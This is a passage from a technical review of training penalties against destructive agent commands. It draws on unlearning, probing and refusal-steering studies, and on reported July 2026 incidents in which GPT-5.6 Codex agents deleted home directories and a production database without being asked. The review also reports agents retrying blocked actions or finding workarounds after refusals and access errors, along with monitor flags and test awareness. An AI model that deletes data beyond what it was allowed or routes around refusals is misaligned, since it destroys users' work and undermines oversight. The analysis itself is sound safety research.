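Every method reduced errors with the standard names and increased them with the new ones. Qi and colleagues also asked the models to call a tool without showing them a list of tools. Each model tended to pick the same tool repeatedly, and this preference became stronger after training with each of the five methods. The methods seem to have reinforced familiar calls instead of teaching the models to read the current tool descriptions.

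If a safety penalty works similarly, renaming a tool could remove some of the model's caution about using it. But these methods mostly promote correct calls, and a penalty on dangerous calls might generalise differently. Increasing the models' attention to the tool definitions when they chose a tool reduced errors with the new names to 8.6% for Llama and 6.8% for Qwen, which shows that the models can use the descriptions.

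### Errors in the span and the scale of the loss

The results above come from a second round of training. In the first round, Kovalenko and Redchych made three errors, and every penalised model did worse than its control. The penalised models' success rates in the shop ranged from 15.9% to 65.1%, compared with 80.3% for the control.

One error was the misplaced span described earlier, and the other was applying NPO's β of 0.1, which suits the log probability of a whole span, to the average log probability per token. With the correct scale, the push to make a span less likely falls to about a tenth of its starting strength once the span's total log probability is 30 below the reference. With the average, the push doesn't weaken that much until the log probability has fallen by 30 per token, which makes each token about ten trillion times less likely. Training did push the spans down by about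 30 per token.

The third error was using the original Qwen3-4B as the reference for the model in training, although fine-tuning had already lowered the log-probability of the bad spans by about 7 per token. For a ten-token span, the total drop is 70, so correcting the scale without also changing the reference would have left the penalty at less than 0.2% of its full strength.

Nothing looked wrong during training, because the penalty's loss fell to zero, as it should when bad turns become improbable. The damage appeared only when the models ran new tasks. The NPO and DPO models left tool calls unclosed, and the NPO model also fell into repeating tokens in 48% of the harder office tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych report no unclosed calls for the unlikelihood loss, which has no β and no reference, so the second and third errors could not affect it. This suggests that the misplaced span was most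 harmful when combined with a penalty that was far too strong.

Other papers describe related problems with tokens that every valid output needs. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns against applying the unlikelihood loss to punctuation and spaces, because the loss becomes very large for tokens the model is almost certain to write. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that when DPO is used on structured text, part of each update can go towards brackets and quotation marks, which don't affect whether an answer is right.

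Reinforcement learning can penalise tool calls without anyone choosing which tokens to penalise. In a common version, every token of a failed attempt receives the same negative credit, including the tokens of tool calls that worked. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves that, among attempts at the same problem, tool calls receive negative credit overall whenever the failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than the successful ones. This can happen even if most attempts succeed.

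When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with tools, the model kept using tools about as often, but a falling share of its calls ran successfully. The unintended penalty seems to have harmed the model's ability to write working calls more than its tendency to make them. To fix this, the researchers raised the credit for tool-call tokens until its average was no longer negative, and retrained the model on calls from successful attempts. They also guided the model's choice between using a tool and answering directly. Together, the three changes improved average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.6 points.

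### Equivalent calls remain untested

EffectWorld can't show whether a penalised agent would switch to an equivalent command, because it has no set of shell commands or tools that produce the same harmful effect in different ways. A drop in unconfirmed calls could mean that the model had become more careful or less able to finish tasks. The main runs also penalised 18 types of mistake together. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might more easily tell a dangerous call from a similar harmless one.

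No published experiment appears to have penalised one spelling of a harmful command and then tested its equivalents. Recent work on agents has mostly varied where the penalty applies:

- *Davinci-Tool* (2026) limits DPO to the turns at which a good and a bad run diverge, and uses the outcomes of the full runs to decide which turn was better.
- *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) includes an option to penalise only the tokens of a failed run about which the model was least certain.
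- *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compares whole runs, because a single score can't reliably distinguish an agent that refuses at the start from one that stops after doing something unsafe.

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, come closest to training on several surface forms. At each step of an expert's run, they sample four possible actions from the model and discard any that are equivalent to the expert's. They then train the model to prefer the expert's action to the most likely remaining one. They present the same pair in different call formats and with different tool names, so that neither the format nor the name becomes a reliable cue.

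For Qwen3.5-2B, this gave 90.9% accuracy with the benchmark's standard tools and 85.5% with altered ones. Without the changes of format and name, accuracy fell to 88.5% and 75.3% respectively, so most of the harm from training on one form did not show up on the standard test. The full method also scored 86.9% on seven kinds of alteration not used in training, so the benefit extended beyond the rewrites it was trained on.

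The penalty on wrong actions may not have produced this robustness. Ordinary training on good examples with the same rewrites reached 83.4% with standard tools and 81.1% with altered ones. The full method, which adds the comparison with wrong actions, raised both scores but had a larger gap between them. All these figures measure whether the model chose the correct action, and an incorrect action is not necessarily harmful.

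## What word substitution, unlearning and internal probes reveal

Research on refusals, unlearning and models' internal states gives indirect evidence about how a token-level penalty would affect equivalent commands that are written differently. Chat models refuse some harmless requests partly because of single words, and models trained to forget a fact often still state it in other words or another language. Agents can also internally represent an action as dangerous and still choose it.

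### Replacing one word in a harmless request

Many chat models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters to measure how much these refusals depend on individual words.

They first found a refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activity linked to refusing. They took 96 prompts and 24 word pairs, each matching a word that suggests harm with a neutral one, such as "bomb" and "garden". They appended each word to each prompt and recorded the hidden state just before the model began its answer. Subtracting the neutral word's state from the harmful word's state isolated the change caused by the harmful word, and averaging these changes gave the direction.

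Because this procedure uses no data on refusals, they had to check that the direction affects refusals. In Qwen3.5-4B, adding half the average change to the hidden state raised the refusal rate on 256 harmless prompts by 0.058. On a benchmark of 1,319 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, subtracting half the average change lowered the rate by 0.029, and subtracting three times the average change lowered it by 0.215.

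To build the word table, they appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse. A word's score is the average distance it moves the hidden state along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes score highest. The word rankings from two halves of the prompts had a correlation of 0.95. The other seven models have their own tables, each based on eight prompts.

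Appending ten high-scoring words to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused raised the refusal rate by 0.37 compared with neutral words. This doesn't show whether the model was responding to the words themselves or to their meaning, because in nearly all the refusals it treated the added word as part of the request.

Replacing a word is a better test. In about 250 harmless prompts per model, Zhang and colleagues replaced the word that scored highest in the table with a synonym. Another language model proposed synonyms without harmful associations, and the researchers used the one with the lowest score. This lowered the refusal rate by 0.05 to 0.29, depending on the model. Replacing a word with a score near zero lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.05.

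The refusal rate fell most in Qwen3.5-27B, from 0.90 to 0.61. Across the eight models, the substitution removed 25% to 44% of refusals, so most refusals did not depend on that one word. A random synonym from the same list lowered the rate by 0.04 to 0.24, so most of the effect came from losing the original word rather than from the table's choice of replacement.

Some of the drop may also reflect a change in meaning. Two other language models checked whether the edited prompts still asked for the same thing, and accepted only 33% and 53% of them. Among the prompts that both accepted, the drop was still 0.05 to 0.20. Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety training, so their results don't show that safety training created this sensitivity. The sensitivity resembles the caution tied to tool names in the office and shop experiments.

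### Suppressing an answer and getting a paraphrase

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping its other abilities. A common test is TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. Since the authors don't exist, researchers can compare the result with a model that never saw the facts. Like the token-level penalty, many unlearning losses lower the probability of an answer token by token, but they usually cover the whole answer instead of a masked part.

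In one TOFU example, a model had learned that an author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, trained it to forget this with NPO, one of the losses from the office experiments. The model then answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability score for the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the model's answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Both scores measure wording, as the string rate does, so they fell even though the model still gave the fact.

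To see whether this was typical, they sampled other answers from the original model and grouped them by probability. The most probable answers were the closest in meaning to the answers they wanted to remove. Both NPO and direct minimisation of log p made these probable answers more likely at first, which is the squeezing effect at the level of whole sentences. NPO kept them likely throughout training, while direct minimisation eventually broke the model, which in one case only repeated the word "always".

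*ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar shift between single tokens. When a model had several likely candidates, NPO could make the second most likely token the most likely. When one token had almost all the probability, suppressing it spread that probability over random tokens.

Li and colleagues' token-level remedy also penalises the k tokens that the model currently finds most likely at each position. It minimises

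L = Σᵥ tᵥ · log pᵥ

where the weights t sum to one. The original token gets a weight of 1 − λ, and the remaining λ goes to the top k tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If those k tokens have a total probability of P, the upward push on an alternative among them is

pⱼ · (1 − λ/P)

which turns downwards only if λ is greater than P. In the invented example with `-rf` at 0.60 and `-r` at 0.20, setting k to 2 makes P equal to 0.80. With λ at 0.5, the upward push on `-r` is 62.5% weaker than before, but it is still upward. Later, once `-rf` has become rare, the safe option `-i` enters the top two and the loss works against it as well.

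The method relies on likely alternatives meaning the same as the original. That was largely true of the TOFU answers, but the most likely alternative to a dangerous command may be a safe one. The gains were also small. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a combined score for forgetting and retained ability rose from 0.58 with NPO to 0.59. A version that also penalises whole answers sampled from the model reached 0.61, compared with 0.64 for a model that was never trained on the facts.

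### Masks in unlearning

Some unlearning methods do use masks. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) limited NPO to the words that carry the unwanted fact, such as the name of a city. Ordinary NPO reduced a score for the model's remaining abilities from 0.76 to 0.11, and masked NPO still reduced it by 74%. The other words in the answers also became less likely, although the loss had no term for them.

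They argue that part of the problem is that NPO can make a token less likely by raising the logits of all the others. Their replacement loss acts only on the unwanted token's logit, and they train on the other words with the ordinary likelihood loss. This preserved much more of the model's ability, with about as much forgetting.

In the invented example, lowering only the logit of `-rf` would scale the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor, and the destructive total would be about 0.63 instead of 0.89.

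In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) learn the mask during training. Their method gives a token a high weight if the model can suppress it without getting worse at the data it should retain. They report that this balances forgetting and retained ability better than methods that penalise whole answers, in an evaluation that includes paraphrases.

This criterion protects useful text but could select the wrong part of a command. If the retained data included `rm -rf build`, suppressing `rf` would conflict with that example, so the method would probably put most of the weight on the folder name `data`.

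### Other languages and indirect questions

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested whether forgetting carries over between languages. They taught small models the TOFU facts in one language, then trained them to forget the facts in that language. They stopped once the probability of the answers had returned at least 95% of the way to its level in a model that never saw the facts. They tested the resulting models in up to 173 other combinations of language and script.

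Two of the unlearning methods, SimNPO and GradDiff, lower the probability of the answer's tokens without a mask. The third, RMU, changes the model's hidden states when it processes the material to be forgotten. In the table, 100% means an answer is as unlikely as it is in the model that never saw the facts.

| | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, original language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
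| Removed, question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed, question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Knowledge left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

With SimNPO and RMU, forgetting carried over better when only the question changed than when the answer's wording changed too. The theory for implicit reward models, which also did badly on paraphrases, predicts this pattern for losses on token probabilities. But the pattern was strongest for RMU, which doesn't use such a loss, so the loss can't be the whole explanation. GradDiff's 110.5% means it made answers less likely than if the model had never learned them, and it may have damaged the model more broadly.

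Averages also hide cases in which a small change in the question restored the answer. Skow and colleagues trained a model to forget the answer to a Hindi question written in Latin letters, and the probability of that answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. For the same question in the usual Hindi script, with the same expected answer, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

Training on more surface forms can make a model reveal unlearned facts less often, but it can also produce more gibberish. In models that had learned the facts in six languages, 55.3% of generated answers still fully revealed the facts after unlearning in English alone. This fell to 19.6% with the best set of three languages and 13.7% with all six, while the share of gibberish rose from 3.1% to 12.9% and then 16.9%. Penalising more spellings of a command might also produce more gibberish, although a few option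 spellings are a much smaller change than several languages.

It is still unclear why forgetting transfers between languages. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that forgetting one simple fact transferred substantially, by about 50%, only to languages with similar words. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) points to shared internal representations. Forgetting spread more between two languages when asking a question in one helped the model answer in the other, with a correlation of 0.50. Both explanations could be true, since languages with similar words may also share more of their representations.

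Indirect questions can expose knowledge too. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five methods and found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones. However, forgetting can survive a change of wording. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) leaves a small model's weights unchanged and alters its activations whenever a question resembles the forgotten material. The results were the same for original and paraphrased questions.

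### Reading danger before the command

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as danger, from a model's hidden states. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, trained probes on command-line agents built from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The agents worked on 98 malicious and 96 harmless tasks in isolated systems. At each step, the probe used the hidden state from just before the agent wrote its next response, so the probe could not rely on how the next command was spelled.

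The probes classified the current step correctly 97.32% of the time on average on tasks kept out of training, ranging from 95.35% to 99.15%. They predicted harmful actions one step ahead with 92% accuracy for one model and 97% for another. Luo and colleagues call this second result preliminary because they had few such examples.

The training data included harmless steps that imitated the syntax of malicious commands, to discourage the probes from learning that syntax. A probe could still have scored well by detecting only that a request was malicious and the agent had not refused it, because all the harmful steps came from malicious tasks, and the only other steps included from those tasks were ones in which the agent refused or showed caution.

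That wouldn't help with the tidying agent, whose user asks for nothing harmful. The probe also didn't fire reliably when malicious instructions came from text the agent read during a harmless task. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) gives broader support for probing. Across six benchmarks, simple probes detected unsafe runs more reliably than separate guard models did.

### Why a danger signal may not affect the action

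A probe shows that researchers can extract information from a hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a probe reads danger along a direction w, and the danger signal moves the last layer's hidden state by an amount s in that direction. For two tokens with output vectors oₐ and o_b, the difference between their logits then changes by

s · ⟨oₐ − o_b, w⟩

If w is at right angles to oₐ − o_b, this is zero. The probe could then detect danger perfectly without the signal making the model any less likely to choose the token that starts a deletion over the one that starts a question to the user. A signal in an earlier layer affects that choice only if later layers use it.

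In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), agents correctly answered more than 98% of direct questions about risks, including whether a command to delete an entire system was dangerous. But they avoided the risky actions in fewer than 26% of the tests.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause in three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models the same workplace scenarios in two forms, asking them either to judge whether to allow or block an action, or to choose their next action from a list of tool calls. They focused on actions that were possible but violated the stated policy.

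A probe trained on hidden states from the judgement task was applied unchanged to those from the action task. It ranked an unsafe case above a safe one 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would be 50%. Information about safety was therefore still available when the model chose an action.

They then shifted the model's hidden states. A shift that reliably made the model judge an action as blocked changed its choice of action only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as a shift designed to change that choice. This comparison favours the second shift, because they derived it from the gradient of the action scores. But in a further test, where the model first wrote that an action should be blocked and then chose what to do, the judgement shift affected the choice no more than a random shift did.

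The written verdict can affect what a model does next. In one of the models, replacing the hidden state at the judgement step strongly affected the later action when it flipped the verdict between "allow" and "block", but had almost no effect otherwise. So asking an agent for a judgement before it acts may still help, although a correct judgement doesn't guarantee a safe action.

### Suppressed or removed

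Changing hidden states can also show whether a model that refuses has lost the underlying behaviour. Luo and colleagues used their probes to choose ten dimensions of the hidden state, then shifted the values of those dimensions to make the agents safer. On steps where the agents had originally acted harmfully, the rate of harmful actions fell from 86.0% to 13.4%, averaged over the three models. The share of broken output, such as endless repetition, rose from 2.2% to 18.5%.

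They then reversed the shift on steps where the agents had clearly refused. The Llama agent produced harmful actions in all 16 cases, and the Gemma agent did so in 63% of 27 cases. This is good evidence that safety-trained models can suppress a behaviour without losing the ability to produce it. It doesn't show whether a token-level penalty would have the same effect, because the experiment did not isolate the training that produced the refusals.

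Suppression would be enough for an agent if it held across every way of writing the action. Each method tests only part of this. Word substitution measures behaviour, but it changes words in the prompt, while a penalty targets tokens the model writes. Unlearning uses the losses most similar to such a penalty and often tests rewordings of the output, but its target is usually a fact. A model can forget a fact without its other answers changing, but an agent that still mistakes `data` for leftovers has a reason to delete it another way.

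Probes come closest to separating an action's danger from the wording of the command, because they can read the hidden state before the model writes the command. If a probe still detected danger after training with the penalty, that would show the model represents the risk, but the agent might delete the folder anyway.

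## Destructive commands in deployed coding agents

OpenAI trains its coding agents not to destroy users' data and has published test scores for this since November 2025. It describes rewarding the agent for leaving a user's changes intact, and doesn't mention penalties on particular commands. In July 2026, users reported that its new GPT-5.6 models had deleted home directories and a production database. In the best-documented case, the agent wrote `rm -rf`, a very familiar destructive command, with the wrong folder as its target.

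### Training that rewards intact edits

The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on a new model for its coding agent Codex, describes how simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to data loss. It names `rm -rf` and three operations in Git, the program that most software projects use to record changes to their files. `git clean -xfd` deletes files that Git isn't tracking, `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, and a forced push can overwrite the shared copy of a project's history.

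OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits the user had made during the task. It therefore added a simulated user to reinforcement learning who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and it rewarded the model for not reverting them.

This reward depends on the outcome, so an agent that undoes the edits loses it whichever command it uses. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also penalises particular commands, and it doesn't give the loss function, any mask, or the reward's weight. It mentions the four operations only when describing the risk, which isn't evidence that the training targeted them.

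The reward also measures, and therefore protects, only the user's edits during the task. The description does not mention a home directory or a database outside the project.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives almost the same account for GPT-5.2-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) adds a change outside the training. The command-line version of Codex received new instructions meant to make the model clarify conflicting edits with the user before it continues. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder exercise, in which agents learned to undo their own changes after a long session while protecting simulated user work, so they had to keep track of who changed what.

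### Scores across versions

The test resembles the training. It places user changes and data in a project where the model is likely to overwrite them, gives the model a task, and measures whether it avoids overwriting them. A score of 0.88 presumably means the model avoided destruction in 88% of runs, although OpenAI reports neither the unit nor the number of runs. If so, one minus the score is close to an effect rate for this kind of damage.

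The last two columns below come from a separate, harder test, in which the agent has to revert its own work after a long session.

| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
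| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (0.88 when retested) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | | |

The first column rises fairly steadily up to GPT-5.5, but training may not explain the whole rise. The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex, which also got the new instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), earlier evaluations used extra prompting to keep models from overwriting data, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without that prompting. The lower score for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, could therefore reflect the missing prompt, a change in the model, or both.

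GPT-5.3-Codex's results also show that a model can do well on one test and badly on another. It scored 0.88 on the standard test but preserved the user's work only 8% of the time on the reversion test, a lower rate than its predecessor's. OpenAI notes that destructive actions can be especially common in reversion and clean-up tasks when users or other agents are changing the same project. Several of the deletions that users later reported happened during clean-ups.

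An agent can also score well on avoidance by doing very little. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a combined score that also requires the model to complete the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. When GPT-5.5 left the user's data alone, it completed the task only about half the time. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so this doesn't prove that caution caused the failures, but the avoidance score alone clearly overstates how often users get what they wanted.

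### The deletions of July 2026

OpenAI had evidence of the problem when it released GPT-5.6 on July 9. Before the release, it had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue real coding sessions by its own staff from the same point, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI said that the absolute rate was low and advised users to supervise the model, particularly during long tasks. It attributed such behaviour partly to the model reading instructions as allowing anything they did not clearly prohibit.

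In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find their names in one part of the system, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. The user had approved this kind of deletion, but Sol chose the wrong machines.

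The first widely shared report came a day after the release. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer had asked Sol for a clean-up in a highly autonomous mode. A sub-agent, to which Sol had handed part of the work, reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf` on his home directory. It deleted most of his files before Shumer stopped it.

Two other developers described similar losses. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, according to Joey Kudish, Sol finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he hadn't requested. A sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory. He later recovered the files from backups. Bruno Lemos lost a production database. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), Sol had decided, without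 being asked, to run "destructive integration tests".

Such accidents may have started before GPT-5.6. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone using a GPT-5.4 model reported asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. They said it instead began deleting files across the whole drive, and they lost about 700 gigabytes. Nobody has verified this account, but it closely resembles the invented example of the tidying agent. GPT-5.4 had scored 0.86 on OpenAI's test.

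### A familiar command and the wrong target

OpenAI's explanation also suggests that the problem was the command's target. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, found that the most common pattern in the reports was the mistaken deletion of `$HOME` described earlier. In the statement Willison quotes, Sottiaux said this mostly happened in full access mode, without a sandbox or automatic review.

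Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. By default, it confines changes to the current project, so an attempt to delete the home directory should fail. Vaughan goes further than Sottiaux and says that every reported deletion happened without these protections. Public reports therefore can't measure how often the model writes such commands. The same command in a sandboxed session would probably produce an error message and no complaint.

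The command in Shumer's case reportedly contained the full path of his home directory, so the danger was visible in the command itself, unlike in the deletion of a redefined `$HOME`. But the path included his account name, so a penalty on its exact tokens would have taught the model to protect only his files.

The database was probably lost in another way. Integration tests, which check how the parts of a program work together, often clear a database before they start. This is harmless if the database is a copy made for testing. If the tests cleared Lemos's real database instead, there may have been no single command that looked dangerous. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the earlier model, observes that in practice the danger comes from a handful of commands. That may be true of most accidents, but a penalty on those commands would not have applied to a test suite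 connected to the wrong database.

These reports are good evidence that destructive effects still occur after training intended to prevent them, but they can't show that a token-level penalty made an agent switch to an equivalent command. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the loss functions it used, and there is no control group, such as a copy of GPT-5.6 without this training. If anything, Shumer's case is evidence against a switch, because the agent used the first command on OpenAI's list of dangerous operations. Any penalty OpenAI put on that string did not eliminate it.

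The reports also can't establish a rate. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI had found a handful of cases and called them extremely rare, but calculating a rate also requires the number of sessions in full access mode. The test scores don't help either. OpenAI built those tasks to provoke mistakes, so Sol's score of 0.83 doesn't mean that it destroys data in 17% of ordinary sessions.

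### OpenAI's response

The first measures changed the system around the model. Sottiaux said in July that OpenAI was updating the developer message (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request), steering more users towards safer permission modes, and adding safeguards to the program that runs the agent's commands. Slashdot also quoted him as saying that the model shouldn't behave this way even in full access mode.

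In August, OpenAI changed Codex to check the target of any deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report by The Decoder. Checking the target addresses the cause better than penalizing `rm -rf`, because the check can allow deleting a temporary folder and block the same command when it would delete the home directory.

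There is some evidence of new training too, but it is weak. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unsigned summary of Sottiaux's account, lists three measures:

- an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`
- stronger automatic checks on risky deletions
- additional reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour

Only the third could change what the model has learned to avoid. The summary doesn't say what the training rewarded or penalised, or which version of the model received it. The version matters because OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 in August but, according to OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, kept the July versions in Codex. Because so many changes came at about the same time, a later drop in deletions would not show whether training caused it.

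### What agents do when something blocks them

An agent that is refused permission for a command may look for another way to do the same thing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of this. In the first, a second model had just refused permission for an action and told the agent not to try anything substantively similar. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. The newer GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did.

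In the second test, the obstacle was part of the working environment, such as an error message denying access. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. OpenAI says most of these situations were low-stakes and its usual safeguards, which were switched off, would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

These are the closest results in OpenAI's cards to one command replacing another. In both, the block was imposed from outside while the agent was working, so it did not change the agent's reasons for acting. A trained penalty might change those reasons or might only make one command less likely, and neither test shows which. But Sol's behaviour makes string aversion more plausible, because it shows that an agent intent on finishing a task often tries another way to do it.

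A June 2026 study found that command denylists for agents are usually incomplete. These lists block commands the model has already written. They don't change how likely the model is to write them, so gaps in the lists are not evidence about a trained aversion.

### Newer models and other developers

Astra also did better in a test set in workplace applications such as email and project management. The instructions were ambiguous and the files or accounts were easy to confuse, but every task had a safe solution. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, Terra and Luna in 2.4%, and Astra in none. When OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, as it does by default for users, the rate was 0.0% for all four, so for this kind of harm a few instructions worked as well as a new generation of training. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones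 for coding, which measured whether a user's edits survived.

In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, an automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. This category includes deleting data without approval, but also behaviour such as disabling monitoring. None of the four examples OpenAI published involves lost data. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but Astra was still flagged less often when OpenAI excluded those tasks.

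OpenAI says that it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks when training Astra, and that it wrote both tests with blocked actions after the training had ended. This is some evidence that learned restraint can carry over to new situations. But the company also changed the early training data and how it graded behaviour during reinforcement learning, so the restraint can't be attributed to the penalties alone.

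According to hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's main alignment concern about the model was "reckless" action. This means dangerous or destructive steps the model takes in pursuit of a user's goal while ignoring common-sense or explicit limits. The category is broader than data loss, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's avoidance scores.

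*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the Astra card, judges that Sol was much worse than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models at avoiding destructive actions and resisting malicious instructions hidden in text. This is one commentator's opinion. A fair ranking would have to give every model the same tasks, permissions and instructions, since a written policy alone took Sol from 2.9% to zero.

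## Penalising and testing the effect instead of the spelling

A developer has four main options for stopping a deletion regardless of how the agent writes the command. They can penalise several spellings together, penalise what the command does when it runs, have another model judge the agent's behaviour, or train the agent on better examples. All four have some experimental support, though most of it comes from tasks other than destructive commands.

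### One loss for several spellings

Let S be a set of unwanted tokens at one position, and P their total probability. The unlikelihood loss for the whole set is

L = −log(1 − P)

Raising the logit of a token j in the set increases P at the rate pⱼ(1 − P), and the rest of the calculation follows the one for a single token:

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ for a token in the set

∂L/∂zⱼ = −pⱼ · P / (1 − P) for any other token

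Gradient descent therefore lowers every logit in the set and raises all the others. In the invented `rm` example, the set contains the three destructive options, and P starts at 0.85:

| Next token | Before | First push on the logit | After gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-rf` | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.004 |
| `-r` | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.004 |
| `--recursive` | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.002 |
| `-i` | 0.10 | +0.57 | 0.98 |
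| other harmless tokens | 0.05 | +0.28 | 0.01 |
| **Destructive total** | **0.85** | | **0.01** |

The last column shows the result of taking many small steps until the destructive total reaches 0.01. This total falls at every step, whereas the penalty on `-rf` alone left it at 0.89. The squeezing effect still operates, but it now shifts probability to `-i`, the most likely harmless option. The drawback is that the agent will probably also ask for confirmation before clearing `build`, unless other training examples counteract this.

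A developer can copy the set of options from the manual page, but a list of whole commands grows too fast because each extra choice multiplies its length. If there were ten ways to write the path, the sixteen ways to write the options would give 160 commands for one program and one folder. A full list would be infinite because scripts can be any length.

### Rewarding any of several synonyms

*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) tested the reverse of this loss, rewarding acceptable tokens instead of penalising dangerous ones. Ordinary training rewards only the word that appears in the text, even when a synonym would fit equally well. The paper's concept loss, −log Σp, rewards the total probability of the word and its synonyms. If the rewarded set were every harmless token at a position, its total probability would be 1 − P, and the two losses would be identical.

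The researchers applied the loss to nouns, verbs and adjectives that form a single token. To find synonyms, they took the model's 100 most likely next tokens and kept up to ten whose internal representations were similar enough to the original word's. In another version, a chat-tuned model picked the synonyms. They trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on about two million tokens each.

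The representations of models trained with the concept loss agreed better with people's judgements of how similar two sentences are. With the first kind of synonym set and one of the two text collections, scores out of 100 were 0.5 to 4.3 points higher than after ordinary training on the same text. Qwen3-1.7B scored 44.2 after ordinary training, 48.5 with the concept loss, and 18.9 when random words replaced the synonyms. Ordinary training on copies of the text with synonyms swapped in also did worse than the concept loss. This suggests that a loss over a set of synonyms can teach a model more about shared meaning than separate examples of each wording.

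Along with these gains, the models became slightly worse at predicting text overall than after ordinary training. The gains disappeared after further training designed specifically to improve the representations. Zhang and colleagues measured representations, multiple-choice answers and word prediction, but not what the models write freely, so the results don't show that penalising a set of synonyms would stop an agent from using an equivalent outside it. Their way of finding synonyms could also group command options incorrectly. A similarity threshold might put `-i` and `-r` in the same set because both are short options of the same program.

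### Penalising the change a command makes

Running the command in a disposable copy of the system removes the need for a list. Let h be 1 if a run destroys the user's records and 0 if it doesn't, and let P now be the probability of a destructive run. Then

∇P = E[h · ∇ log π(run)]

where π(run) is the probability of everything the model writes in that run, and E is the average over runs that the model itself produces. Sampling runs and checking h gives an estimate of this average, which covers every destructive command in proportion to how often the agent uses it. Reinforcement learning can then subtract points for each destructive run.

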